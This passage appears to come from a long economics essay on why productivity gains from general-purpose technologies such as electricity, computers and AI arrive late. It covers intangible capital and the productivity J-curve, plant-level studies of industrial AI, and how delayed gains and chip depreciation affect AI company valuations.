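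There is good evidence that factories become more productive as they gain experience with their machinery. A cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, added no new machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3% a year. The evidence for computers is thinner. Greenwood's *The Third Industrial Revolution* describes a study of 297 firms between 1987 and 1991 in which the useful work that firms got from new computers grew by about 28% a year, with a wide margin of error. Greenwood calculates that learning alone would add 1.4% a year to output if computers account for 5% of output. It would add only 0.4% a year if computers' share of output is 1.4%, the figure from Oliner and Sichel.

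Learning costs can also explain the slowdown only if they were large compared with what firms were spending on computers. Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, estimated in 1999 that the disruption from installing computers had outweighed their benefits since the mid-1970s. By his estimate, computers lowered output growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year and would start raising it only when the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel objected that computers need support staff and training for as long as a firm has them. Kiley's account is also hard to reconcile with the late 1990s, when firms bought computers faster than ever and productivity growth still rose.

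Another difficulty is that learning to use computers is unlikely to have started the productivity slowdown, though it may have prolonged it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies* that productivity growth had been declining for more than a decade before Intel produced the first microprocessor in 1971. Studies of individual firms give stronger evidence that reorganisation matters, but they don't show what caused a national slowdown.

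### Which industries gained after 1995

Growth in output per hour rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel divided the increase up like this:

| Source of the increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Greater efficiency in making computers and their chips | 0.26 |
| Greater efficiency in making other chips | 0.11 |
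| Greater efficiency in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Changes in workers' skills | −0.13 |
| **Total** | **1.05** |

(The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

Computer and chip makers accounted for half of all growth in total factor productivity in these years, although computers were only 1.3% of business output and chips were worth another 0.9%. Outside those industries, much of the gain was in retail, wholesale trade and finance. Jorgenson (2001) wrote that a productivity revival was under way in the rest of the economy.

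The internet contributed very little to the rise in productivity at first. Oliner and Sichel started from a generous estimate of $135 billion for online sales in 1999 and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the cost. The saving would be about $15 billion in a $7 trillion business economy, or 0.2% of output spread over several years. Investors were paying very high prices for internet shares at the time, and those shares crashed soon afterwards.

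Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought the benefits of computers were much narrower. In 1999 he argued that all of the lasting improvement in productivity growth came from computer manufacturing, and that the rest was the temporary boost productivity gets in a boom. Productivity in computer-making had grown by 25.1% a year before 1995, when computers were 0.9% of output, and by 35.1% afterwards, when they were 1.5%. Multiplying each growth rate by the matching share of output gives contributions that differ by 0.3 percentage points, which matched his estimate of the lasting improvement. Revised government data then raised that estimate to 0.5 points, leaving 0.2 points for the rest of the economy.

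The next few years brought evidence against the idea that the boom explained the rest. Oliner and Sichel noted in 2002 that output per hour had risen by 2% during 2001, far more than is usual in a recession. Productivity growth then stayed high until about 2004. Gordon's broader claim, that computers would not do as much as electricity, has held up better.

A decade later, Acemoglu and his co-authors looked for the gains in American manufacturing by comparing industries that used a lot of information technology with those that used little. They focused on industries that use computers, since computer-making would otherwise dominate the results. On some measures, productivity had grown somewhat faster in the heavy users, but they found no such advantage after the late 1990s. They were more surprised that output in the heavy users shrank relative to other industries. Where output per hour did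 rise faster, it was because employment fell even faster than output.

If computers had made these factories much more efficient, I would expect the factories to have cut prices and sold more. But the study leaves out retail and finance, where many of the gains seem to have been. It also has the same weakness as the hydropower study by Fiszbein and his co-authors, because a comparison between industries can't detect a gain that all of them had. I think the study is good evidence against large and continuing gains in manufacturing, but weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

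### The surge lasted nine years

Productivity growth fell after about 2004, well before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis can't have started the decline. John Fernald finds that the slowdown was concentrated in the industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He concludes that growth returned to normal after firms had made a set of one-time gains (see also his chapter with two co-authors, "The Rise and Fall of Exceptional U.S. Productivity Growth", in *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, edited by Lindsey, 2015).

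A retailer can replace paper stock records with a computer system only once. While it and its competitors do so, productivity in retail grows quickly. When they have finished, they keep the higher level, but growth returns to its earlier rate unless another improvement of the same size follows. Computer manufacturing also came to contribute less to productivity growth, as official figures showed chip prices falling much more slowly than in the late 1990s.

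The surge added about 1.3 points a year for nine years, which left output per hour about 12% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate of 1.5%. That is a large gain for a country, but it disappointed the many people who had expected the faster growth to continue. Economists argued at the time about whether the 1990s were temporary good luck or a permanent change. Productivity growth eventually slowed, though the gain from the surge lasted.

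The surge only returned productivity growth to its 1948–73 rate and did not make up for the slow years before it. In Greenwood and Yorukoglu's model, output per hour returns to its old trend after about 40 years, or around 2014. By then, actual US output per hour was about a third below the level it would have reached by growing 2.8% a year since 1973. Computers don't explain the whole gap, because other things also held growth back. The size and duration of the eventual gains still matter to investors, because a share price based on nine good years would have been very different from one based on thirty.

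### Electricity and computers side by side

Jovanovic and Rousseau made the most systematic comparison of electricity and computers. To avoid dating each era from a famous invention, they began it when the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry. They measured electricity by its share of horsepower, and computers by the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock. By these measures, the electric era began in 1894 and the computer era in 1971. They ended the electric era around 1930, when adoption levelled off, and left the computer era open because computers were still spreading when they wrote.

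| | Electricity | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the era | 1894 | 1971 |
| Adoption stopped accelerating | about 1905 | about 1997 |
| Fall in price, relative to other prices | 10-fold, 1903–2000 | 10,000-fold, 1960–99 |
| Productivity slowdown | milder | deeper |

Electricity spread through industry faster and more evenly than information technology did. The leading industries had put more than 5% of their capital into information technology by 1975, while some others invested little in it until after 1985. Households adopted the two technologies at about the same speed. Nearly 70% of American households had electricity by 1929, 35 years into the electrical era.

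This is odd because computers got cheaper much faster than electricity did. The price falls in the table work out at about 21% a year for computers and 2% for electricity. But Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that falling prices can slow adoption. If a $1,000 computer will cost $790 next year, a firm that isn't sure what to do with one has a good reason to wait. They also think the effort of learning to use a computer held households back, whereas with electricity the obstacle was getting wires to rural areas.

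Productivity growth in both eras was lower than in the decades just before, and it improved later. Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that Paul David had been right to see the same process in both. They expected growth to be faster in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Their paper came out in January 2005, just as the surge was ending. The forecast still has more than twenty years to come true, but growth in the first decade fell short of it.

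### Only the winners are on the list

Jovanovic and Rousseau chose electricity and computers because both had changed the whole economy. Economists usually classify a technology as general-purpose after it has succeeded, so histories of such technologies leave out the failures. This selection problem makes the historical record look more encouraging than it is.

Looking back can make long waits seem more likely to lead to large gains than they are, because historians write about the technologies that succeeded. Suppose ten technologies each went through twenty years of heavy spending and poor results, and three eventually produced large gains. Someone who read only about those three would conclude that long waits always led to gains, when the real rate was three in ten. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to become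 cheap enough to use almost everywhere, and the US government worked on nuclear-powered aircraft until 1961, but nobody cites those aircraft as an example of a lag.

One remedy would be to identify general-purpose technologies before their economic effects are known. Bekar and co-authors argue for defining them by six technological characteristics instead of by those effects. An economist could then classify a technology as general-purpose early and keep that classification even if the technology failed. But Petralia (2018) found no consensus on how to identify these technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau don't think a sharp line separates them from other technologies, because most technologies spread, improve and prompt further inventions to some degree.

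Larger samples have the same problem if researchers choose them in the same way. Greenwood cites a study of 265 innovations that took an average of 41 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual spread. This average helps show how slowly successful innovations spread, but it leaves out innovations that firms tried and abandoned, because those never reach 90%.

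## What must firms change before a new technology pays?

Buying a new technology often costs less than changing the firm to use it. In the late 1990s, a company that installed one software system to run its orders, stock and accounts typically spent about $20.5 million to get it working. Hardware made up less than 4% of that and software 16%. Most of the rest went on redesigning the company's procedures and training its staff.

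*Complementary investment* is economists' term for the spending on training, redesigned work, data and new products that a technology needs before it pays. This spending creates *intangible capital*, lasting assets without physical form, such as know-how and ways of organising work. Accountants treat most of the spending as a running cost, like electricity, so many of the assets never appear in a company's accounts.

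Factory owners had to rearrange their machines to get the most out of electric motors. Firms with computers often had to change who made the decisions.

### Computers and decentralised work

A clerk with a computer can see a customer's whole history on one screen. If she still has to send every refund to a supervisor for approval, the customer waits about as long as before. The firm gains more by letting her approve refunds herself, but then it has to train her and give the supervisor other work.

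In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) looked for this pattern in roughly 300 large American firms. They used a mid-1990s survey in which managers described whether employees worked in teams and who decided the pace and method of the work. They scored each firm's decentralisation from the answers and compared the score with the firm's stock of computers.

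The question was whether computers and decentralised work are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more alongside the other. Let *f*(*C*, *D*) be a firm's output, where *C* is 1 if it has computers and *D* is 1 if it has decentralised its work. The two are complements if

$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) > f(1,0) - f(0,0)$$

The left side is what computers add in a decentralised firm, and the right side is what they add in a centralised one.

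In a 1999 working paper, Bresnahan and colleagues found signs that computers, reorganised work and new products complement one another, both in what firms chose to adopt together and in their productivity. Firms that adopted all three also tended to employ more skilled people. Managers in the survey thought computers increased workers' autonomy and the skills they needed. In an earlier summary of this research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms that combined computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, while firms that bought computers without changing the work could end up worse off.

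The gains also took years to build up. Among large American firms, the extra output associated with computers was up to five times as large when measured over five to seven years as when measured over one. This is what one would expect if firms spent those years reorganising.

But these are all correlations. A firm with excellent managers may buy computers, trust its staff and make good products, and it would have done well without the computers. A firm that has had a good year may spend the spare cash on new equipment. The survey also didn't record how firms organised their work until around the end of the period, so it can't show whether they reorganised before they saw the gains. The French cotton mills are better evidence on this point.

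### Ten dollars of value for a dollar of computers

Share prices offer another way to look for assets that accountants miss. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, studied more than a thousand large American firms between 1987 and 1997. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

market value = *a* × computers + *b* × other plant and equipment + *c* × other recorded assets

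If a firm had only the assets on its books, each dollar of them should add about a dollar to its market value. Investors wouldn't pay much more, because a competitor could buy the same equipment at the list price. The estimated increase in market value per dollar of assets was between one and two dollars for ordinary plant and equipment, but ten dollars or more for computers.

Each dollar of computers a firm owned was associated with about $10 of market value. Hitt and his co-authors concluded that a dollar of computers usually came with about nine dollars or more of other assets, such as software, trained staff and redesigned work. Firms with both many computers and decentralised work had especially high valuations, which supports this conclusion.

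The correlation problem applies here too, because successful firms may both have high share prices and buy more computers. The project costs at the start of this section are a useful check, since they don't depend on share prices. If hardware is 4% of a project's cost and everything except hardware and software is 80%, the firm spends $20 on other things for every dollar of hardware. That makes nine dollars of hidden assets plausible but doesn't prove the figure, because the spending includes projects that failed.

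Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019) estimated in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* that intangible capital related to information technology made up about a quarter of firms' total assets by 2016. A small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share of it.

### The productivity J-curve

Hidden investment on this scale distorts productivity figures. While a firm is building know-how, it pays people whose work isn't counted as output, so its productivity looks worse than it is. Later the know-how helps produce output that is counted, but the know-how itself isn't counted as capital, so the firm's productivity looks better than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) names this pattern after its shape on a graph, a dip followed by a longer rise.

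If hours and recorded capital stay the same, the error in measured total factor productivity growth is roughly:

error ≈ (intangible capital's share of income × its growth) − (intangible investment's share of output × its growth)

At first, intangible investment rises quickly while the stock of intangible capital is still small. Unmeasured output then grows by more than unmeasured input, so measured productivity growth is too low. When investment levels off, the stock keeps growing for a while, so unmeasured input grows by more and measured productivity growth is too high. Once both stop growing, the error in productivity growth disappears, even if the firm still spends heavily on keeping its know-how up to date.

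In this invented five-year example, a firm has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of output a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work for two years, and five for a third year. The know-how they build is worth as much as the output they would otherwise have produced. Starting in year four, that know-how adds 20% of its value to output each year. The firm's equipment doesn't change.

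| Year | Staff on redesign | Recorded output | Know-how built that year | Output including know-how | Growth in recorded productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $10.0m | – | $10.0m | – |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m | −10.0% |
| 2 | 10 | $9.2m | $1.0m | $10.2m | +2.2% |
| 3 | 5 | $9.9m | $0.5m | $10.4m | +7.6% |
| 4 | 0 | $10.5m | – | $10.5m | +6.1% |
| 5 | 0 | $10.5m | – | $10.5m | 0% |

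In year three, for example, 95 people produce $9.5 million, and the $2 million of know-how built so far adds another $0.4 million.

The firm's efficiency never changed, although its recorded productivity fell by 10%. The whole $0.5 million increase in output came from $2.5 million of extra capital, which earns 20% a year. If statisticians counted the know-how as both output and capital, total factor productivity would be flat for all five years. A J-curve can therefore appear even when a technology brings no lasting gain in efficiency.

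In year two, outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the redesign was working, because recorded output would be $9.2 million if it was and $9.0 million if the know-how were worthless. Even if the redesign succeeds, the firm gives up $1.9 million of output over three years and then gains $0.5 million a year, so it isn't ahead until late in year seven.

### How much productivity the statistics missed

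Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied this idea to the whole American economy. They used share prices to estimate how much intangible investment went with each dollar of recorded investment. They then added the missing investment to output and the missing capital to inputs, and recalculated total factor productivity. After adjusting for intangibles connected with computer hardware and software, their estimate of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure.

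The gap had already reached 11.3% by the end of 2004, according to the revised working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Most of the continuing effect came from software. Firms have continued to invest in new software and the changes that go with it, so their hidden investment has kept growing.

These numbers are large, but hidden investment explains little of the fall in productivity growth after 2004. The gap grew from 11.3% to 15.9% in thirteen years, so official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points. Even if official figures had missed no growth before 2004, hidden investment would account for only about a fifth of the slowdown, though this compares two different measures of productivity. Since there was already a gap in 2004, the true contribution is probably smaller.

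The effect of AI was small at that time. Funding for AI start-ups had risen from $500 million in 2010 to $4 billion in 2016. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that the three economists inferred from this that hidden investment in AI may have been 0.55% of output in 2017. A few billion dollars of start-up funding is weak evidence for an estimate about the whole economy.

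### AI in American factories

National figures can't show whether individual firms go through a J-curve. Ricoh's insurance claims division seems to have, since its costs tripled before its productivity did, but that is one division. The best large test comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of plant managers, which produced data on about 28,500 plants for 2021.

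*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used AI before ChatGPT was released. They used it to inspect products with cameras, forecast sales or predict when a machine would need repair. Managers most often gave cost as the obstacle (43%), followed by having no use for AI (28%).

The researchers gave each plant a score for how much AI it used, and compared plants using the standard deviation, a common measure of how widely plants differ from the average. Before any adjustments, plants that scored one standard deviation higher produced about 10% more. Those plants were also bigger and in different industries, and allowing for these differences removed almost all of the advantage. After allowing for management, workers' education, age and capital as well, total factor productivity was 1.3% lower in the plants with more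 AI. The change from +10% to −1.3% is a good reason to be careful with the earlier studies of computers, which had less information about each firm.

A second test followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. It compared each firm with its own past to remove the effects of permanent traits, such as consistently good management. Productivity fell by about 2% for each standard deviation increase in AI use. The researchers had to assume that practically nobody used AI in 2012, which seems reasonable.

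The third test produced a much larger estimate, a loss of 44% in total factor productivity and $11 million in profit, which is about what an average plant earns in a year. The researchers needed a factor that made some plants use more AI but had no other connection with productivity, and they chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers had not named it used slightly more AI, and the researchers attributed the difference in productivity between the two groups to that extra use.

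The 44% estimate applies only to plants that used AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample, so it can't be taken as the usual loss from installing AI. These plants were also much less likely than average to have digitized their information, so they may have had little data for the AI to use.

The estimate is also sensitive to other differences between the plants it compares. Plants whose managers didn't report lacking expertise used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI than the others, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. The method multiplies that productivity gap by about twelve, including any part of it that AI didn't cause. For instance, a manager who has looked into AI closely enough to know what expertise is missing may run a better plant. The researchers found no productivity gap in two kinds of plant where having the expertise didn't lead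 to more AI, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Older firms lost most

All three tests point to an initial loss, and older firms lost the most. The equation that McElheran and her co-authors fitted to the 2012–17 data implies that one standard deviation more AI produced a gain of about 3% at a five-year-old firm, no gain or loss at a firm of about 13, a 2% loss at a 25-year-old firm and a 4% loss at a 50-year-old firm. Firms trying to enter new markets or launch new products also lost less than others.

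As old plants took up AI, many dropped established management practices that seem to have been working, particularly having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers calculate that this could account for about half of the productivity loss in plants over 25 years old. The calculation uses the same fragile method as the 44% figure, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

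This loss differs from the one in the five-year example, where the firm's total output never fell and the dip came from leaving know-how out of the accounts. McElheran and colleagues think the factories had real disruption as well, because unfinished goods piled up, and plants bought more robots and cut staff. Investors have more reason to worry about real disruption, since the lost output may not leave a useful asset behind.

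The evidence for a recovery is weaker. Among firms that survived until 2021, those with a standard deviation more AI in 2017 had 0.8% more growth in employment over the four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. Although the earlier 2% loss was in a different measure of productivity, the average firm had apparently regained only a fraction of it. The paper also gives a figure of about 2% for young businesses, but in the fitted equation that applies to a firm about one year old. For a ten-year-old firm, the figure is 0.8%.

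These figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, so they may overstate the gains. The researchers acknowledge that the later gains are less certain than the early losses. Plants that belonged to the same company as AI-using plants also became more productive, which suggests larger benefits. A company can lose money at the plant where it tries out AI and recover some of it at its other plants.

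### A weaker test on banks

There is little firm-level evidence yet on whether generative AI causes a similar dip. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied 809 American financial institutions between 2018 and 2025. He estimates that adopting generative AI lowered a bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of the owners' money) by 4.28 percentage points. The estimated drop was 5.17 points for smaller banks and 1.29 for larger ones.

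The evidence is poor. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if it mentions generative AI in its financial filings, but a mention is a weak measure of how much the bank uses the technology. He also measures profit, and a bank's profit can fall because of interest rates or bad loans even while its staff become more productive.

The estimate is also implausibly large. It corresponds to a loss of 0.46% of a bank's assets a year. American banks usually earn about 1%, so installing AI would have used up nearly half of a typical bank's profit. Kikuchi had also predicted that large banks would suffer more because their old computer systems are more complicated, but found the opposite and attributed it to economies of scale. The manufacturing study is a much better guide to the early costs of AI, although it covers older technology.

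### Using share prices to measure hidden capital

Economists often infer how much intangible capital a firm owns from its share price. Estimates made this way can't independently support some investors' argument that a price that looks excessive may be fair because the firm owns far more than its accounts show. The usual method subtracts the firm's tangible assets from its market value and counts the remainder as intangible capital. As Cummins (2005) states in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, this method depends on the stock market valuing the firm correctly. If the market misprices the firm, the remainder includes the pricing error.

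When investors overvalue a firm, the resulting error in its estimated intangible capital is proportionally larger. A hypothetical firm has $100 million of recorded assets, including $10 million of computers. Its shares and debt are worth $150 million, so it appears to have $50 million of intangible capital, or $5 for each dollar of computers. If investors have overpaid and the firm is really worth $125 million, it has only $25 million of intangible capital, or $2.50 per dollar of computers. In this example, overpaying by 20% doubles the estimate of intangible capital.

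Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reduce the effect of any single boom by estimating one average relationship over many firms and years. But their method still assumes that share prices are about right on average. They acknowledge that they treat part of a firm's market value above the cost of its recorded assets as intangible capital, where others might see overvaluation. Their 15.9% estimate therefore isn't evidence that the share prices behind it were justified.

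In *The Stock Market and Capital Accumulation* (2000), the economist Robert Hall calculated how much capital American companies must own if investors value them correctly. The market value of non-financial companies more than tripled between 1990 and 1999, after adjusting for the rising price of capital goods. Purchases of buildings and equipment could not account for this increase, so Hall concluded that companies had built up a great deal of intangible capital.

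Hall's method also assumes that firms don't earn lasting monopoly profits. The published version, Hall (2001), keeps this assumption. If a company earns high profits because it has no serious rivals, its share price will be high, and the method will count its market power as know-how. This is a problem for any industry that a few firms dominate.

The method gives its strangest results when share prices fall. American shares dropped steeply in 1973 and 1974. If market value measures capital, companies must have lost a large part of their capital in two years, or the capital they had must have become much less valuable. Hall could not tell which from share prices alone, because the answer depended on how quickly he assumed firms could build or shed capital:

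- If firms adjust quickly (about 50% of the way in a year), the price of capital can't stay far from what it costs to make, so most changes in market value are changes in the amount of capital. On this assumption, companies lost capital in 1973–74.
- If firms adjust slowly (about 10% a year), almost the whole decline was a fall in the price of capital. Companies kept their buildings and know-how, but investors valued them less.

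Faster and slower adjustment both fit the same share prices. Hall thought faster adjustment more reasonable, though he noted that a survey of earlier research favoured slower adjustment. He also calculated that, after wages and other costs, a unit of capital produced about 9% a year in the 1950s, 0.5% in the 1970s and 17% in the 1990s. It is more plausible that investors changed their minds than that corporate capital almost stopped being productive for a decade.

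Hall checked whether the 1990s boom looked irrational. Returns from 1994 to 1999 were 7.7 percentage points a year higher than normally expected, with a standard error of 3.7 points. He considered this within the usual range, partly because people had picked out those years after seeing the boom. His data end in 1999, and share prices started falling the next year. Anyone who continued his calculation would again have had to decide whether capital had vanished or its price had fallen.

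The same ambiguity affects the evidence on AI. Tambe and his co-authors found that firms investing in AI had high market values before they had higher revenue or productivity. They took this as a sign that investors expected large returns from hidden assets, but overexcited investors would have produced the same pattern.

Cummins allowed for the possibility that share prices were wrong and still found that the organisational capital connected with information technology earned about 70% a year. That return is high but well below what earlier studies had implied, so the intangible capital is probably real, though share prices probably overstated its value.

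## When does a delay in gains lower a share price?

A delay lowers a share price when it is longer than investors expected. Prices also fall when investors start to expect smaller profits or require a higher return, and either change can lower a price as much as several extra years of delay.

### A delay that investors expect

Suppose a company will make no profit for *N* years. In year *N* + 1 it makes a profit of *C*, and its profits then grow at a rate of *g* a year for ever. If investors require a return of *r* a year, and *r* is higher than *g*, the company is worth

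$$V = \frac{C}{(r-g)(1+r)^N}$$

For example, let *C* be 10, *r* 10%, *g* 4% and *N* 5, so the first profit comes in year six. Five years from now, the profits will be worth 10 ÷ 0.06, or 166.7. Dividing that by 1.1 once for each of the five years gives a value of 103.5 today.

Investors who pay 103.5 know the company will make no profit for five years. If everything goes to plan, it will be worth 113.8 after one year, because the profits will be a year closer. The shares rise by 10% a year during the wait, which is the return investors required. A long lag therefore does not in itself make shares fall.

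Now suppose that investors learn at the end of the first year that the profits are still five years away. The company is again worth 103.5, so the share price has not changed, but investors have missed out on a 10% return. If this happened every year, the price would never move. A lag that investors discover gradually may therefore bring years of poor returns without a crash. For the price to drop by 10% at once, investors would have to learn that all the profits will come about 13 months later than they thought.

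When a company announces that a product will be late, the change in its market value gives a direct measure of what an unexpected delay costs. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 such companies in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997). The announcements lowered the companies' market value by an average of 5.25%, beyond what normal market movements would explain. In the formula, delaying all of a company's profits by about seven months has the same effect. According to an article from Georgia Tech, the effect was negative whatever stage of development the product had reached.

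When a delay is announced, investors also have a specific date on which to revise their expectations, but a three-year delay in the productivity gains from AI would come without an announcement.

### Later, smaller or riskier profits

Different kinds of bad news have quite different effects on the company in the example:

| What investors learn | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 103.5 | – |
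| Profits start three years later, at the same size | 77.8 | −25% |
| Profits start three years later, at the size they would have reached by then | 87.5 | −15.5% |
| Investors now require 11% a year instead of 10% | 84.8 | −18% |
| Profits start three years later at the same size, and investors require 11% | 62.0 | −40% |

If a company's profits start three years late but at the size originally planned for the first year, the company stays three years behind its old plan permanently. This could happen if all its customers took three years longer to reorganise. If profits instead start at the size they would have reached by then, the company loses only those three years of profits. A data centre that opens late in a market that has grown without it is closer to this second case.

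Raising the required return by one percentage point widens the gap between *r* and *g* from six points to seven, which lowers the value by a seventh. Heavier discounting during the wait accounts for the rest of the fall. A delay and a higher required return can easily occur together, because a company that misses its targets may also look riskier.

The price falls by less if investors already suspected a delay. Suppose they had thought the three-year delay, with profits the same size, was 50% likely. They would have paid about 90.6, halfway between 103.5 and 77.8. The price would then fall by 14% if the delay were confirmed, or rise by 14% if investors learned that profits were on time.

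Debt makes the percentage fall larger for shareholders. If the company owes 40, its shares are worth 63.5. The same three-year delay lowers the value of the business by 25.7 but leaves the debt unchanged, so the shares fall to 37.8, a loss of about 40%. If investors also start to require an 11% return, the shares lose 65%. The loan may also fall due before the profits arrive, and a sound company could then fail because nobody will lend it more.

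### Running the formula backwards

Investors can also start from a price and ask what profits would justify it. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) does this for OpenAI and Anthropic, using their spring 2026 funding-round valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion, respectively. In the main case, the discount rate is 15%, the cash left after all costs and investment rises from −10% of revenue to 25% over ten years, and growth after that is 2% a year. Under these assumptions, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten to justify its valuation, compared with about $24 billion a year at the time of its funding round.

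Changing one assumption at a time gives these results for OpenAI:

| Assumption | Revenue needed in year ten | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | $1.32 trillion | – |
| Negative cash flow for five years, then zero in year six | $1.44 trillion | +9% |
| 10% discount rate | $0.57 trillion | −57% |
| Cash margin reaching 40% | $0.80 trillion | −40% |
| Half as much value after year ten | $2.17 trillion | +64% |

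Six years without positive cash flow lower the company's value surprisingly little in Peterson's example, because about three quarters of that value comes from cash it would generate after year ten, and because Peterson delays the cash but not the growth in sales. If customers were slow to find uses for AI, sales would probably be late too. At a 15% discount rate, moving the whole stream of cash back by three years would lower its value by 34%.

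Many combinations of assumptions fit the same valuation, so Peterson can't tell which one investors had in mind. The valuations are also rough, because investors in private funding rounds often buy preferred shares with contractual protections. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) puts headline valuations an average of about 48% above the fair value of ordinary shares.

The same paper criticises the standard formula because it treats spending as fixed in advance even when managers can stop or expand it. Suppose a project will cost 70 to build next year and will by then be worth either 120 or 40, with equal chances. A company that has to build it gains 10 on average. A company that can cancel if the project is worth only 40 gains either 50 or nothing, which averages 25. News of a long lag therefore hurts a company less if it can stop spending. Not every company can. Peterson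 cites a report that Anthropic must pay about 80% of its long-term infrastructure commitments even if it doesn't use the capacity.

### Assets that can't wait

In the example, the delay only postpones the company's gains. For many assets, a delay also shortens the time in which they can earn money. A drug that launches two years late has two fewer years of sales under patent, because the patent still expires on the same date.

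An AI chip has a similar problem, because newer chips make it obsolete whether or not anyone is using it. At a discount rate of 10%, a chip that earns 30 a year for five years is worth about 114. If it stands idle for the first two years, it is worth only about 62. The loss depends heavily on how long the asset lasts:

| Asset earning 30 a year | Value if used at once | Value if idle for two years | Loss |
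|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that lasts three years | 75 | 23 | 70% |
| Chip that lasts five years | 114 | 62 | 46% |
| Railway line that lasts forty years | 293 | 241 | 18% |

Buying the five-year chip for 100 would be a good investment if customers were ready, but a bad one if they were two years late.

According to Wang and Chen, AI equipment pays off only if its yearly revenue covers the purchase price divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and the required return on the money invested. With a required return of 10%, equipment that costs 100 must bring in 26.7 a year on top of running costs if it lasts six years, and 43.3 if it lasts three.

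Waiting for electricity can also keep computing capacity out of use. Data centres in some American regions wait more than five years for a grid connection. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) added the value of the computing lost during the wait to the cost of each power source. Off-grid solar panels and batteries, wired to avoid converting the current, were rarely the cheapest source based on energy costs alone. With the cost of waiting included, they were cheapest in 85% of locations, or 55% if developers could build gas plants faster.

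### How long does an AI chip keep earning?

The largest cloud companies spread the cost of their AI hardware over about five or six years. Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, thinks the hardware has an economic life of about three years. According to his figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), Nvidia's H100 chip made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends the use of five to six years.

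If Brightman is right, reported profits are too high in the early years. A company that spreads a cost of 100 over six years records an expense of 16.7 a year, when the true expense is 33.3 a year for three years. Investors who put the reported profit into the valuation formula would pay too much even if they predicted the timing of AI's gains correctly.

Second-hand prices seem to support Brightman. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay listings for older Nvidia chips and found that the A100, released in 2020, had lost 84% of its value by March 2026. By then the V100, released in 2018, had lost 99% of its value and sold for $60.

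Rental contracts suggest a longer life for AI chips. CoreWeave, which rents them out, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Its chief executive said that prices for older chips were as high as they had been years earlier, or higher.

Both can be true, because the buyer of a used chip also needs power, cooling and expertise to run it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that the companies with all three are mostly the ones trying to sell old chips. An A100 already running in a data centre is therefore worth far more than one sold on its own. The paper also expected H100s to become uneconomic in data centres short of power once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were plentiful. CoreWeave's contract for even older chips is evidence against this, although its chief executive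 had an incentive to mention his best deals.

The rental evidence comes from a period when demand for computing exceeded supply, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the gains from AI came late. Customers who cut their budgets would probably give up the oldest and least efficient chips first. A six-year life could then be much too long, even if it is right during a shortage.

A long lag does less harm to an owner who has already recovered the cost of a data centre. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data centre could pay for itself in about a year at the rental prices cloud companies quoted in October 2025, though with a wide margin of error. The estimate uses on-demand prices and assumes that customers keep paying them. On these figures, a long lag would do the most harm to the most recent buyers of chips.

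AI models lose their commercial advantage even faster than chips. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between them. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies. But the market grew so quickly that, among leading models still on sale after a year, the typical model's revenue had barely fallen. Large companies with their own contracts probably switch more slowly.

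The know-how a developer carries into its next model lasts longer, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead still shrinks by 40 to 50% a year. The developer therefore has to keep paying for new models while its customers reorganise. If the company in the earlier example had to spend 5 a year during the three extra years, its value would fall by 32% instead of 25%.

### Productivity can rise without raising suppliers' profits

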